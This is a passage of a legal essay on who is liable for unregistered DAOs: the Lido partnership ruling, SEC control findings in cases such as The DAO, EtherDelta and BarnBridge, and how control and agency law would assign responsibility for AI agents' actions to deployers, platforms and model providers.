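Andrew Samuels, the plaintiff in the Lido case, needed the partnership theory more because he conceded that the investment firms he was suing had not themselves violated the securities statute. He argued that Lido DAO had violated it by soliciting purchases of unregistered tokens, and that the firms owed him money as its partners.

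California defines a partnership in the usual way, as co-owners carrying on a business for profit. Lido's business is staking. It pools customers' Ether, a cryptocurrency, and has selected operators put it up as collateral so that they can help confirm transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum pays rewards for this work. Customers receive 90 percent of the rewards, and the operators and the DAO receive 5 percent each. Chhabria used the complaint's figures to estimate the DAO's income at about $50 million a year. He found it plausible that the founders had set out together to make money this way, and he considered that enough to establish that some partnership existed.

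The defendants gave several reasons why Lido could not be a partnership, including that there was no agreement to share profits and losses and that Lido had not yet paid any of its income to token holders. Chhabria answered that in California profit sharing is evidence of a partnership, not a requirement. Dragonfly, one of the investment firms, had cited a decision to the contrary, but that decision concerned joint ventures, which do require profit sharing. Partners must intend to carry on a business together for profit, but they need not intend to become partners. Two friends who buy a food truck and start selling lunches can form a partnership without ever discussing partnership.

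This also limits a defense that Compound's token holders might raise. Blockworks' *Token Transparency* (2026) states that Compound's token carries no right to distributions of revenue. A defendant could cite that as evidence that token holders are not co-owners, but under the California rule that evidence alone would not decide the case.

Chhabria rejected the seemingly stronger objection that Lido's tokens traded freely. By default, nobody can join a California partnership unless all the existing partners consent, and the partnership must buy out a partner who leaves. Anyone could buy Lido's tokens on an exchange and sell them to a stranger the next day. But Chhabria reasoned that partners can change these default rules by an agreement, which can be oral or implied. Lido's founders had designed it to work through transferable tokens, so he could infer that they had agreed to let people enter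 and leave by trading.

Chhabria's reasoning could have been circular, because he inferred the terms of a partnership agreement from the public trading of tokens, the same feature that made Lido look unlike a partnership. He avoided this by first considering the founders, who had allegedly started a business together before the tokens had a public market. The question about trading was then how other people could join an existing partnership, and an implied agreement is a reasonable answer. Whether the founders actually agreed to let people join this way is a matter for evidence.

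The defendants also relied on the rule that choosing another legal form weighs against a partnership. Lido's founders had set up some companies, but allegedly only to run a website, and the companies denied in their own documents that they controlled Lido. The investment firms were registered entities too, but this did not help them because in California a corporation can be a partner in a business separate from its own.

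### Which investors stayed in the case

The founders had created one billion tokens, put 36 percent in the treasury, and divided the rest among themselves and early investors. Samuels argued that large holders ran the DAO by voting their tokens, so its partners were those with "the capacity to meaningfully participate" in the business. Dragonfly and Robot Ventures answered that a partner must have the power of ultimate control, which no single investor had. Chhabria rejected this, reasoning that the partnership as a whole has to control the business, while each partner needs only a right to take part in managing it.

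He then went through the four firms individually.

Paradigm had bought 100 million tokens, or 10 percent of the total, in April 2021. Another investment firm had written that Paradigm guided Lido's development on a central question, how far to decentralize. On its website, Lido praised Paradigm's expertise in governance and credited it with contributing to research and writing code. Andreessen Horowitz had bought $70 million worth of tokens, announced that it would contribute as a "governance participant," and expressed a view on what Lido should focus on. Chhabria thought the facts alleged in the complaint were "easily" enough to make both firms partners.

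Dragonfly's case was harder to decide. It had bought $25 million in tokens and then voted to approve the sale of more tokens to itself, while saying that it looked forward to being more active in governance. Chhabria found this sufficient.

Robot Ventures and others had together bought 30 million tokens, and Samuels did not specify in his complaint how many belonged to Robot Ventures. Lido had called the firm a key "strategic partner," and one of the firm's founders had praised the DAO. But Samuels had not alleged that Robot Ventures took part in governance or said it would. Chhabria dismissed the firm from the case but left Samuels free to ask to add it again if documents later showed that it had been active.

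Under the CFTC's test, Dragonfly would have been the clearest member, because it is the only one of the four firms that Chhabria described as casting a particular vote. Yet he found its position less certain than those of Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. He gave weight to money and influence in any form, including advice and technical work.

His test is fairer to small holders but much less predictable. He did not say how many tokens make participation meaningful, and he did not fully separate the ability to participate from actual participation. He inferred Andreessen Horowitz's ability partly from the size of its purchase, but he also mentioned what it had said and done. It is therefore unclear whether an investor with 10 percent of the tokens could avoid liability by staying completely silent.

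### The dispute over forum posts

The ruling alarmed many people in the industry, including some at Andreessen Horowitz. Critics warned that even posting in a DAO's forum could now make somebody liable for what other members did. DL News' *Why a16z’s uproar over the Lido DAO ruling is ‘overblown’* quotes Nathan van der Heyden of Aragon, which makes tools for DAOs. He thought the reaction was exaggerated because the judge had only allowed the lawsuit to go ahead.

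Chhabria mentioned one opinion from Andreessen Horowitz, alongside the firm's $70 million purchase and its public promise to take part in governance. He did not write that a forum post creates liability. Someone who writes a post but holds few or no tokens would have a strong argument against being a co-owner.

The critics still had a point about uncertainty. Chhabria said that evidence might show a partnership of the founders alone, or one that included everyone who had voted or even everyone who held a token. A cautious lawyer could reasonably tell a client to post less. Much of the evidence against the three firms came from public statements about how useful they intended to be, so investors may leave such statements out of their announcements. This is a milder form of the problem Mersinger raised about voting, because a large investor that says less in public may still have the same influence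 in private.

### What the broadest test would make of the plaintiff

In April and May 2023, Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens. Paradigm had acquired more than 750,000 times as many. Samuels sold his at a loss in June and sued that December on behalf of everyone who had obtained the token since December 16, 2022.

If holding a token made someone a partner, Samuels would have been a partner in Lido, the organization he was suing, while he owned his 132 tokens, and so would every member of his proposed class. Some defendants argued this and invoked a doctrine that can bar a securities claim by someone who bears at least roughly equal responsibility for the violation. Chhabria rejected the argument because nothing in the complaint suggested that Samuels had helped to run Lido or was equally to blame for its failure to register the tokens. Even if a later court called him a partner, the defendants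 would have to show that he was equally responsible.

The table applies each test to the facts that Samuels alleged.

| Test for membership | Paradigm | Dragonfly | Robot Ventures | Samuels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a token | Member | Member | Member | Member until he sold |
| Has voted | Depends on its voting record | Member | Depends on its voting record | No allegation that he voted |
| Can take a meaningful part in management | Member | Member, but a closer call | Not on these allegations | Not a member |
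| Founder | Not a member | Not a member | Not a member | Not a member |

Plaintiffs in these suits have good reason to avoid the broadest test. It would give them more people to collect from, but it could make the plaintiffs themselves liable. It would also cover people who could not have voted, since some exchanges do not let customers vote the tokens they hold there. The plaintiffs in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, the Southern District of California case that produced the first ruling to accept the partnership theory, nonetheless used a broader definition than Samuels did.

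The founders-only test is simple and spares small investors, but an investor that buys a tenth of the organization and helps to direct it would also owe nothing. With Lido's founders out of reach, the plaintiff might have nobody left to sue.

### How partners divide the bill

If the court in the Lido suit entered a $50 million judgment against the DAO and found that Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly were its partners, the class could in principle recover the full amount from any one of the three firms. California partners are jointly and severally liable unless they have agreed otherwise.

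To take a partner's property, a creditor needs a judgment against that partner as well as one against the partnership, and must normally try to collect from the partnership first. If the treasury yields $20 million, the remaining $30 million can come from the partners. The creditor need not try the partnership first if, for instance, it is bankrupt or a judge finds that its assets are clearly insufficient. With a DAO, the parties may dispute whether money in a smart contract that nobody will unlock counts as available.

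A partner that pays more than its share can then seek contribution, meaning reimbursement from the other partners. The investment firms can also bring other suspected partners into the lawsuit without waiting for judgment. Chhabria relied partly on this when he answered the objection that Samuels had picked out a few wealthy defendants. Samuels had no duty to identify every partner, because the defendants he named could pursue the rest. But it is hard to collect from someone in hiding, so in practice the partners who are easy to find also cover the shares of those who aren't.

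It is hard to say how large each partner's share would be. The default rule gives partners equal shares of profits and losses. If a partnership included 10,000 token holders, each would owe $3,000 of the remaining $30 million, whether they held 132 tokens or 100 million. A judge would have good reason to infer that members of a DAO had agreed to share in proportion to their tokens, since their votes are counted that way. If the same loss were spread across all one billion tokens, the holder of 132 would owe about $4. But under either rule, the shares only determine what the partners owe one another, and an unpaid creditor could still demand the whole $30 million from one of them.

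Joining later can also reduce a member's liability, because a new partner is not personally liable for obligations the partnership took on earlier. Paradigm invested about a year before Andreessen Horowitz, and exchanges began listing the token during 2022. Chhabria left for later how much each firm's liability should be reduced for this reason.

### Where the two suits stand

The latest reported rulings in both suits concern arbitration. Donoho reports that in September 2025 the trial court refused to send the Lido case to arbitration because the request came too late. In October the Ninth Circuit ruled on the appeal in the Compound case, adding that Andreessen Horowitz could not have insisted on arbitration even if it had asked promptly, because the clause it relied on was in a contract between the exchange Coinbase and its customers, to which the firm was not a party.

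No later ruling in either suit had attracted notice by December 2026, although one or both could have settled quietly. No court appears to have decided, on full evidence, who belongs to an unregistered DAO. Chhabria allowed the parties to begin exchanging documents immediately after his November 2024 ruling. Voting records and private messages between the founders and the firms would be much better evidence of who ran Lido than the announcements and blog posts in the complaint.

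### Who could be a partner in an AI agent

Most deployments of AI agents do not raise this problem. If a corporation runs an agent, the corporation is liable for its debts and the shareholders ordinarily are not. Membership matters when several people run an agent as a business without registering a company, or when two companies run one together.

Suppose a programmer, her brother and a friend set up a persistent agent that buys secondhand cameras online and resells them. The programmer writes its instructions, her brother puts up $20,000 for stock, and the friend handles returns. They split the profits each month. The agent is not a partner, but the three people are probably general partners under California's definition, even if they think of the business as a hobby. If the agent takes $40,000 for cameras it never delivers, and the business owes refunds, a buyer who can't get a refund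 from the business account could pursue the brother, even though he has never read the agent's instructions.

If the brother instead lends the $20,000 at a fixed rate of interest and has no say in the business, he is a creditor. California law presumes that someone who receives a share of the profits is a partner, but makes exceptions for money paid as wages, rent or repayment of a debt. Sharing gross revenue does not by itself create a partnership, so a marketplace does not become a partner merely by keeping 10 percent of every camera sale. If the brother's "loan" gives him a third of the profits indefinitely and a veto over what the agent buys, a court would have reason to ignore the label.

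Steering an agent also doesn't make someone a member by itself. A consultant who adjusts the camera agent's instructions for $100 an hour may be liable for careless work, but she doesn't own the business. People who have both some ownership and some control, as Paradigm allegedly had at Lido, are the most exposed to liability. An investor therefore has reason to worry if she funds an unregistered project in return for a share of its profits and also chooses the markets in which its agent operates.

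The same applies to firms. If a retailer and a software developer build a pricing agent together, both supervise it and divide the profits, they could be partners in that business, even though each is a corporation. A clause in their contract denying any partnership would be useful evidence, but would not necessarily bind a court or an injured customer. Calling a firm a partner in marketing doesn't necessarily make it one. Lido called Robot Ventures a strategic partner, and Chhabria still dismissed the firm from the lawsuit. Firms also don't become partners merely because their agents trade with each other.

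If a project publicly sold tokens that carried votes on an agent's strategy and a claim on its profits, courts would face almost the same dispute over membership as in the DAO cases. A fund that held 15 percent of the tokens and wrote most of the proposals would resemble Paradigm. Someone with $20 worth would resemble Samuels, and could count as a member if the court adopted the broadest test.

A customer who pays for a service is normally not a partner in the business that provides it. The wholesaler in the earlier example pays a software company a monthly fee to use its purchasing agent. The wholesaler tells the agent what to buy, but only for its own warehouse. It has no share in the software company's profits and no vote on how that company does business, and the software company has no stake in the wholesaler's sales. The wholesaler may well be liable for the agent's purchases as its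 deployer, but that does not make it liable for what the same software does for other customers.

Receiving money that a system generates is different from owning the business that runs it. Lido's users receive 90 percent of the staking rewards, far more than the DAO keeps, yet Samuels did not claim that this made them partners. They are earning a return on their own Ether, and the 5 percent that goes to the operators is payment for a service.

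The distinction can disappear if a provider rewards its customers with votes. The trading service behind Ooki DAO gave governance tokens, as well as interest, to people who supplied assets for others to borrow. Under the CFTC's test, such a customer became a member by voting once. An AI company that rewards loyalty with governance tokens could create the same problem for customers who thought they were only buying a service.

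## Deciding who was in control

A person can be held liable for a DAO's violation without being a member. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has looked for the people who controlled the business in practice, even when they called it decentralized, and has mostly avoided deciding who belongs to a DAO. This approach began with a DAO that collapsed within weeks of raising its money.

### The DAO of 2016

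That organization was called The DAO. The German company Slock.it and its co-founders wrote the code and presented The DAO as something like a venture fund without managers. People would buy tokens with Ether, vote on which projects to fund, and share in any earnings. Between April 30 and May 28, 2016, The DAO sold about 1.15 billion tokens for some 12 million Ether, then worth about $150 million.

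The DAO's code let a token holder who wanted to leave withdraw a share of the Ether, but it sent the money before reducing the holder's balance. On June 17, when The DAO had not yet funded any projects, an attacker exploited this flaw with a contract that responded to each payment by requesting another while the balance was still unchanged. The attacker moved about 3.6 million Ether this way, nearly a third of the total.

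A waiting period in the code kept the attacker from spending the money for several weeks. Slock.it's founders and others used the time to campaign for a change to Ethereum itself. Most of the network adopted the change on July 20, moving The DAO's Ether to an address where token holders could reclaim what they had paid.

### Why the SEC discounted the votes

In its July 2017 report, the SEC considered whether The DAO's tokens were securities. Under *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.*, a 1946 Supreme Court decision, an investment is a security if people put money into a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the managerial efforts of others. If token holders had really managed The DAO by voting, they would have been relying on their own efforts, and the tokens would not have been securities.

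The SEC concluded that token holders had relied on Slock.it, its co-founders and the "curators" Slock.it had chosen. No proposal could reach a vote until the curators had put the recipient's address on an approved list. The curators also controlled the order in which proposals came up and could halve the required turnout every other week. Token holders could propose replacing a curator, but that proposal also needed the existing curators' approval before it could reach a vote.

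Investors had good reason to think the founders were in charge of The DAO. The founders had promoted the project, launched its website and said they expected to submit the first serious proposal. After the sale, they monitored The DAO and stepped in when problems appeared.

The SEC considered the holders' votes largely perfunctory, because proposals did not necessarily give holders enough information to decide well. The holders were also numerous, scattered and mostly pseudonymous, so they could hardly organize to overrule anyone.

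The SEC brought no charges, but used the report to warn others that securities law could apply to similar sales. The report is therefore an agency's opinion about who managed The DAO, which nobody contested and no judge reviewed. The SEC did not find that the founders or curators owed anyone compensation for the theft.

### EtherDelta and its single operator

In November 2018, the SEC for the first time charged the person behind a decentralized exchange. Zachary Coburn had written EtherDelta, a smart contract that let people swap Ether for other tokens. The SEC found in a settled order, *In the Matter of Zachary Coburn* (2018), that he had caused EtherDelta to operate as an unregistered exchange.

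Coburn had told users on Reddit that there was "no 'exchange owner' holding your funds." That was accurate in a sense, since EtherDelta kept no accounts for its users' money, as the law firm Steptoe (2018) pointed out. No one actively managed the taking and execution of orders either, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Brings First Enforcement Action Against a Digital Assets Trading Platform* (2018). When a buyer clicked on a seller's offer, the smart contract checked both sides and completed the trade.

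But Coburn ran nearly everything around that contract. He created the website, which displayed the 500 best offers on each side of a market. EtherDelta stored the full list of offers on its own server, not on the blockchain. He researched tokens before adding them to a list of about 500 "official" ones. A 0.3 percent fee on trades went to an account he owned. He alone had the administrator key, although he could use it only to change the fee and the account that received it.

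The SEC concluded that Coburn had "complete and sole control" over operations and should have known his actions would contribute to a violation. He agreed to pay $313,000 in profits and interest plus a $75,000 penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. The order covers the period up to December 15, 2017, shortly after he agreed to sell the business. Steptoe noted that the SEC had not alleged fraud or harm to customers, or identified which of the 3.6 million orders on the platform involved securities.

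The key's limited powers make this case useful for thinking about AI agents. Coburn could not change the trading rules once the contract was running, and he did not approve individual trades. His control came from the website, the order book and the fees. A deployer who doesn't review an agent's purchases in advance could be in much the same position.

### BarnBridge and Mango

BarnBridge DAO had token holders who voted, so its founders had a better argument that somebody else was in charge. The DAO pooled customers' cryptocurrency, lent it out through other platforms, and sold "SMART Yield bonds", which were claims on the interest. Customers put in more than $509 million. The SEC's *BarnBridge DAO Agrees to Stop Unregistered Offer and Sale* (2023) announced a settlement over the DAO's failure to register the bonds and the pools. The DAO gave up nearly $1.5 million, and its founders, Tyler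 Ward and Troy Murray, each agreed to a $125,000 penalty. None of them admitted or denied the findings.

The SEC called the two founders the DAO's "de facto executives," according to K&L Gates' *SEC's Settlement With BarnBridge DAO* (2024). They oversaw the website and hired programmers to write and test the smart contracts. Revenue from the bonds paid the salaries of the founders and the teams they led.

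The founders also dominated the voting. Reed Smith reports that they were the two largest individual holders of the governance token and that every proposal that passed had needed their votes to reach the minimum turnout. They could therefore veto a proposal by not voting, though this alone does not show that they could pass whatever they liked. CoinDesk's *SEC Blasts 'Purportedly Decentralized' DAOs in $1.7M Settlement with BarnBridge* (2023) reports that when the DAO voted in October 2023 on whether to settle with the SEC, the founders carried the proposal with their own tokens.

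In the settlement, the DAO agreed to reprogram the software controlling the pools to block new deposits from investors. DeFi Education Fund's *How Far is the SEC Willing to Reach into DeFi?* asks what would have happened if the DAO had been technically unable to do this. The settlement doesn't answer that question, because somebody at BarnBridge was evidently able to change the software.

The SEC took a different approach to Mango Markets, a trading platform, in September 2024, charging three entities and no individuals. The entities were Mango Labs, a Wyoming company based in San Francisco; Blockworks Foundation, which was registered in Panama; and Mango DAO, which the SEC called an "unincorporated business entity."

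The SEC (2024) accused each entity of particular acts. It accused the DAO and the foundation of raising more than $70 million by selling unregistered governance tokens. It accused the foundation and Mango Labs, but not the DAO, of acting as unregistered brokers because they had allegedly recruited users, advised them on investments, helped them open accounts and regularly handled their money. The three agreed to pay nearly $700,000 in total and to destroy their tokens, again without admitting or denying the allegations. An SEC official said that the label "DAO" does not change "the reality of who is behind a project."

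As settlements, all three are better evidence of which facts the SEC considered important than of what a court would have decided.

### Private suits against one-person DAOs

Private plaintiffs have made similar arguments, in varied legal terms, about the closely held DAOs in Christopher's study. Halston Thayer, who bought a supposedly unique digital collectible, sued the artist Matt Furie, his company and PegzDAO as agents of one another. The summonses listed the same address for all three, and one set of lawyers filed a single answer for them. Everyone seems to have understood that the DAO was Furie, although Christopher notes that nobody used the term "alter ego." The case settled in about five months.

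Hu Chun Liang said that Olympus DAO had broken contracts with him for promoting its tokens. He had to work harder to find a person, because he knew the people in charge as "Apollo" and "Zeus." He traced Apollo to Daniel Bara in Connecticut through an electronically signed contract and a phone call. Liang alleged that an inner circle could withdraw smart contracts without consulting anyone, and he included a partnership claim near the end of his complaint. The defendants contested the federal court's jurisdiction but not the DAO's existence as an entity.

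The clearest alter ego claim came from three programmers who said PatronsDAO and a related company had not paid them for months of work. They alleged that Weston Palmer was chief executive, secretary and chief financial officer of both, mixed the DAO's money with his own, and used the DAO as a shell. Plaintiffs typically make these allegations when they want an owner to pay a company's debts. The programmers obtained defaults against Palmer and the DAO, but dropped the DAO from the case before it lapsed.

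By contrast, the fund that sued Hector DAO blamed the DAO for nearly everything, described no specific act by Farooq Hassan, and said he was liable as one of the DAO's "principals." That would be weak grounds for finding that he had control, and the case stalled before any judge assessed it.

Christopher considers the alter ego approach effective because the DAOs responded and the cases typically ended in dismissals that she presumes were settlements. She may be overstating its effectiveness, since no judge in these cases ruled on whether a DAO was its owner's alter ego. The defendants may have responded mainly because the plaintiffs had found real people with addresses. The doctrine also adds little when one person owns an unregistered DAO, because that person is a sole proprietor and is already liable for the business's debts. It matters more if the owner has put a registered company between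 themselves and the business.

### The recurring marks of control

The SEC relied on much the same kinds of facts each time, as the table shows.

| Case | Power over the system | Website and customers | Money | People and votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO | Founders wrote the code; curators decided what could go to a vote | Founders launched the website and promoted the tokens | Founders planned to seek funding for their own project | Slock.it chose the curators |
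| EtherDelta | Coburn alone could change the fee | Coburn created the website and vetted tokens | 0.3 percent of trades | Coburn worked alone |
| BarnBridge | The DAO could block new deposits | Founders oversaw the website | Revenue paid the founders' salaries | Founders hired programmers and could defeat any vote |
| Mango | Two companies helped to develop the platform | The same companies recruited and advised users | They regularly handled customers' funds | The SEC charged no individual |

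The power to pause a system belongs with these marks. The bZeroX founders' administrator keys, for example, allowed their company to suspend trading.

No single sign proves that someone was in control. A freelance designer can run a website without any say in what it sells, and an auditor might hold an emergency key only to stop a theft. But someone who also collects the fees and hires the staff is usually in control. The fees are probably the most useful evidence for a plaintiff, because they have to end up in somebody's account.

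### Voters too weak to manage but able to owe

The SEC's 2017 report treated voters in The DAO as investors who depended on other people. That is hard to reconcile with the CFTC's theory, five years later, that anyone who had voted in Ooki DAO was a member who could be liable for its penalties. *How DAOs Factor Into Litigation, Enforcement, and Restructuring* (Bloomberg Government, 2023), written by lawyers, concluded that active token holders might now be liable as general partners, but suggested that liability for actually controlling a violator might be a better fit.

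The two positions can both be correct because the legal tests differ. Securities law concerns whether buyers could realistically manage the business, while partnership law requires only that a partner have a right to take part. In *Williamson v. Tucker* (1981), a federal appeals court accepted that even a general partner's share can be a security if the partner has too little real power to protect it. A small token holder could therefore, in theory, be an investor without real control under securities law and a fully liable partner under partnership law.

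That result may be coherent, but it is hard to defend as fair. Judge Chhabria's approach in the Lido case mostly avoids it. Samuels could allege both that his tokens were securities because he depended on others and that Paradigm was a partner because it was one of those others. The Bloomberg Government lawyers reach a similar conclusion by looking at what holders voted for. A holder who approved an improper deal seems more exposed to liability than one who had no part in a decision managers made alone.

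### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The SEC has since become much less likely to bring cases like EtherDelta or BarnBridge. Under its chair, Paul Atkins, it has moved away from making policy through enforcement, according to Goodwin's *Digital Currency & Blockchain Quarterly Litigation Update*. In October 2025 Atkins promised targets of investigations more access to the evidence and at least four weeks to respond to proposed charges. He also criticized past cases that used more resources than the harm to investors justified. SEC staff have said in letters that they would not recommend enforcement action over particular tokens if the issuers sell them only for use on a network or in a rewards program.

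Atkins still calls fraud a priority, so a founder who lies about being decentralized remains at risk. The change concerns which cases the SEC chooses to bring. It leaves the definition of an exchange, state partnership law and the alter ego doctrine in place. A future chair could return to the old policy.

Private plaintiffs have meanwhile kept suing. In November 2025, a company and three individuals brought a class action against OceanDAO, two related companies and the people behind them. According to Goodwin's description of the complaint, the founders presented the organization as a DAO but moved more than 660 million tokens, which they had promised to reserve for the community, to a company whose sole director was one of the founders. That company allegedly converted the tokens and sold most of the proceeds. The allegations are unproven, and the defendants planned to contest jurisdiction.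 The plaintiffs rely on the familiar theory that insiders controlled a supposedly decentralized treasury.

In December 2025, a federal judge in Florida granted partial summary judgment to investors in LGBCoin, a token based on a political meme. LGBCoin was not a DAO, and one man had authority over the finances of both organizations behind it. Goodwin concludes that the SEC's more relaxed guidance on such tokens will not protect issuers from private suits, particularly if one promoter dominates the project.

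### A control checklist for AI agents

Most of the signs of control have a counterpart in an AI agent. The person assigning responsibility can ask who set the agent's goal, gave it permissions, paid for its computing, read its logs and could stop it. The DAO cases suggest also asking who kept the profits.

| Question | Where to look | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The deployer's instructions, and any standing instructions from the platform | A user's short request may matter less than pages of default instructions the user never saw |
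| Who gave it permissions? | Account settings, spending limits and connected tools | An employee may have accepted a default that connected everything |
| Who pays for the computing? | Invoices and the card on the account | The payer may be a reseller, a parent company or the victim of a stolen password |
| Who reads the logs? | Alert settings and records of who opened the logs | Many people may have access while nobody looks |
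| Who can stop it? | Shutdown controls, and records of anyone testing them | The person may learn of the problem too late |
| Who keeps the profits? | Fees, commissions and sales records | A flat subscription fee shows little about control |

Permissions deserve particular attention because whoever grants them also decides what others can choose. Voters in The DAO could pick only from proposals that the curators had let through. If a clerk must approve 300 purchases a day that an agent suggests, and sees only the supplier and price of each, the clerk's approval is about as perfunctory as The DAO's votes. The manager who designed the process and decided what the clerk would see has much more control than the clerk over what the agent buys.

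The checklist only helps to find people who might be liable. Even if the answer to one of its questions is yes, a court still needs a legal rule that connects that person's control to the harm, and the rules differ for deployers, developers and partners.

### When several companies share control

Coburn had sole control of EtherDelta, which is less common with AI agents. Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent runs on the platform of a software company, which rents the model from a third company. The wholesaler has told the agent never to run short of printer paper and has limited each order to $5,000. One Sunday night the agent misreads a stock record and, starting at 11 p.m., places a $4,900 order every ten minutes. By 2:10 a.m. it has placed 20 orders and spent $98,000.

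The wholesaler set the goal and the limit on each order. The platform wrote the agent's standing instructions and decided not to offer a daily limit. It can see every order as it happens and suspend any agent. The model provider shaped how the agent reasons and could close the platform's account, but doing so would also cut off all the platform's other customers. None of the three had "complete and sole control," and each can point to something another could have done.

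One approach is to follow the SEC's treatment of Mango, which matched each of the three entities to the acts it had allegedly carried out instead of asking which one controlled Mango Markets as a whole. Here, one could ask separately who controlled the spending limit, the reading of stock records and the response to unusual orders. The wholesaler chose a limit that was easy to get around, but the platform offered no better one. If the model had misread the record after the provider updated it without notice, the provider's role would also need to be examined.

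The wholesaler also has a stop button in the platform's app, but it was useless for the three hours that mattered because the wholesaler's staff were asleep and the platform sends a summary of purchases only at 8 a.m. The button is therefore weaker evidence of control than it looks on the checklist. If the platform had sent an alert after the third order, and a manager had stopped the agent within 15 minutes, only four orders would have gone out, for $19,600. Whoever decided against an alert had more practical control over the other $78,400 than the people with the button.

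The answer changes if the wholesaler switched off the platform's alerts because they were annoying, or if the manager got an alert and ignored it. Having a stop button should count heavily against someone who knew, or had chosen not to know, that there was a reason to press it.

Treating every power to intervene as a reason for liability would also give companies an incentive to give up those powers. A model provider that checks its logs for fraud would look more liable than a competitor that deletes them unread, although customers and the public are safer with the first. The EtherDelta case suggests that giving up powers may not protect companies much anyway, since the SEC charged Coburn even though his key could barely change anything. For AI agents, it would make sense to consider the controls a company could reasonably have kept as well as those it had.

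Control can also change hands while an agent is running. The SEC limited its findings against Coburn to the time before the sale of EtherDelta took effect, even though the smart contract could keep running under its new owners. An agent's spending limit or list of tools may change several times in a week. An investigator therefore needs the settings from when the harm occurred and a record of who had changed them, because somebody may have fixed the settings afterward.

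## When a deployer answers as principal for what an AI agent did

When one person acts through another, agency law usually determines whether the person in control is liable for the harm. It can make a principal responsible for a contract or an injury that the principal knew nothing about. A deployer whose software buys paper overnight is in much the same position as that principal.

### How agency works between people

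Suppose the wholesaler hires a human buyer, Dana, to do the work of its purchasing agent. American courts usually take the definition of agency from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) breaks the definition into four requirements. The principal must show that it wants the other person to act. That person must act on the principal's behalf, be subject to the principal's control, and either agree to the arrangement or start the work. The arrangement meets all four requirements when Dana takes the job, whatever her contract calls her.

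A principal may have only slight control over its agent. It needs the right to give instructions while the agent works, and it keeps that right even if it never uses it. A client has this kind of control over a lawyer, even though the client cannot dictate the lawyer's professional judgment.

Dana has actual authority to do what she reasonably believes the wholesaler wants, based on what it has told her. If it has told her to spend no more than $5,000 on an order, she has no actual authority to spend $8,000. But the paper mill may not know about the limit. Apparent authority protects the mill if something the wholesaler did, such as making Dana head buyer, led the mill to reasonably believe that she could place the order. The wholesaler then owes the mill $8,000 and can address the overspending with Dana. The wholesaler can also ratify (adopt) the order afterward, for instance by selling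 the paper once it knows what she did.

A separate rule covers injuries and applies mainly to employees. Chang cites a federal appeals decision under which a little control is enough to make someone an agent, but an agent is an employee only if the principal has a much broader right to direct the work. If Dana backs the company van into the mill's gate while collecting paper, the wholesaler must pay for the gate, even if it trained her carefully. If she borrows the van to visit her sister and hits a fence, the wholesaler probably owes nothing, because she was not driving it for work.

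### Why DAO plaintiffs relied on partnership

Agency law has played a small part in the DAO suits. Halston Thayer sued an artist, his company and his DAO as agents of one another, but the artist was behind both the company and the DAO. In a large DAO, a plaintiff would have to show that a particular token holder had the right to instruct whoever caused the harm. Andrew Samuels could not easily have shown this about Paradigm, which held a tenth of Lido's tokens and could be outvoted on any proposal.

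Under partnership law, each partner is by default an agent of the partnership in its ordinary business, and all the partners are liable for the partnership's debts. A plaintiff who proves that a firm is a partner therefore doesn't need to prove that it gave anyone orders.

Unlike a member of a DAO, a single deployer can't be outvoted. The wholesaler writes the purchasing agent's instructions, can change them at any time, and receives the paper the agent buys. If the program were a person, the wholesaler would clearly be its principal.

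### A legal agent has to be a person

Under the Restatement, a computer program cannot be an agent because an agent must be able to hold rights and owe duties. The program is only an instrument of the person who uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody expected. A plaintiff therefore cannot sue the purchasing agent, and it cannot reimburse its deployer.

A court can still hold the deployer liable by treating what the program did as the deployer's own act, as if a manager had placed the order by hand. Or it can apply agency rules by analogy, as if the program were Dana. The choice rarely matters for contracts, but it can decide an injury case.

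Suppose an AI agent runs the heating in an office building and turns it off during a frost. A pipe bursts and causes $30,000 of damage to the shop next door. The building's owner had chosen a well-tested system and set sensible alarms. If the law treats the agent as only a tool, the shopkeeper ordinarily has to prove that the owner was careless, and may get nothing. If the law applies the rules for employees by analogy, the owner pays whenever a human caretaker would have been careless to do what the agent did.

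| What the AI agent did | Treated as the deployer's own act | Agency rules by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Placed an order within its instructions | Deployer bound | Deployer bound |
| Exceeded a limit the seller could not see | Deployer usually bound | Deployer bound through apparent authority |
| Exceeded a limit the seller knew about | Deployer may escape by proving a mistake | Deployer not bound unless it ratifies |
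| Injured a stranger despite the deployer's care | Deployer usually not liable | Deployer liable if a human employee would have been careless |
| Did something unconnected with its task | Depends on the deployer's care | Deployer probably not liable |

Scholars disagree about how far to take the analogy. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging AI programs by objective standards such as reasonable care, and making the people and companies that use them responsible for meeting those standards. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt finds agency law useful for describing the problems of delegating to software, but doubts that its usual remedies will work. The incentives and monitoring an employer uses with a buyer may be much less effective with a program that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

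Kolt's doubts are about preventing harm, and they don't weaken the case for making the deployer pay once harm has happened. A business that replaces its caretaker with software shouldn't owe the neighbors less. A better argument against the employee analogy is that the employee rule partly depends on what the employee was trying to do. At a June 2026 hearing in a case about a shopping agent, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to Stockopedia. That question has no settled answer, so a court that borrows the employee rule will need another way to decide when an AI agent has acted outside its job.

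Courts have barely begun to address this question. In its August 2026 ruling in the same case, the Ninth Circuit said there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents. The three decisions lawyers cite most often each settle a narrower question.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. The site's chatbot wrote that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out such requests after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for the flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused the discount.

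In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission." He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

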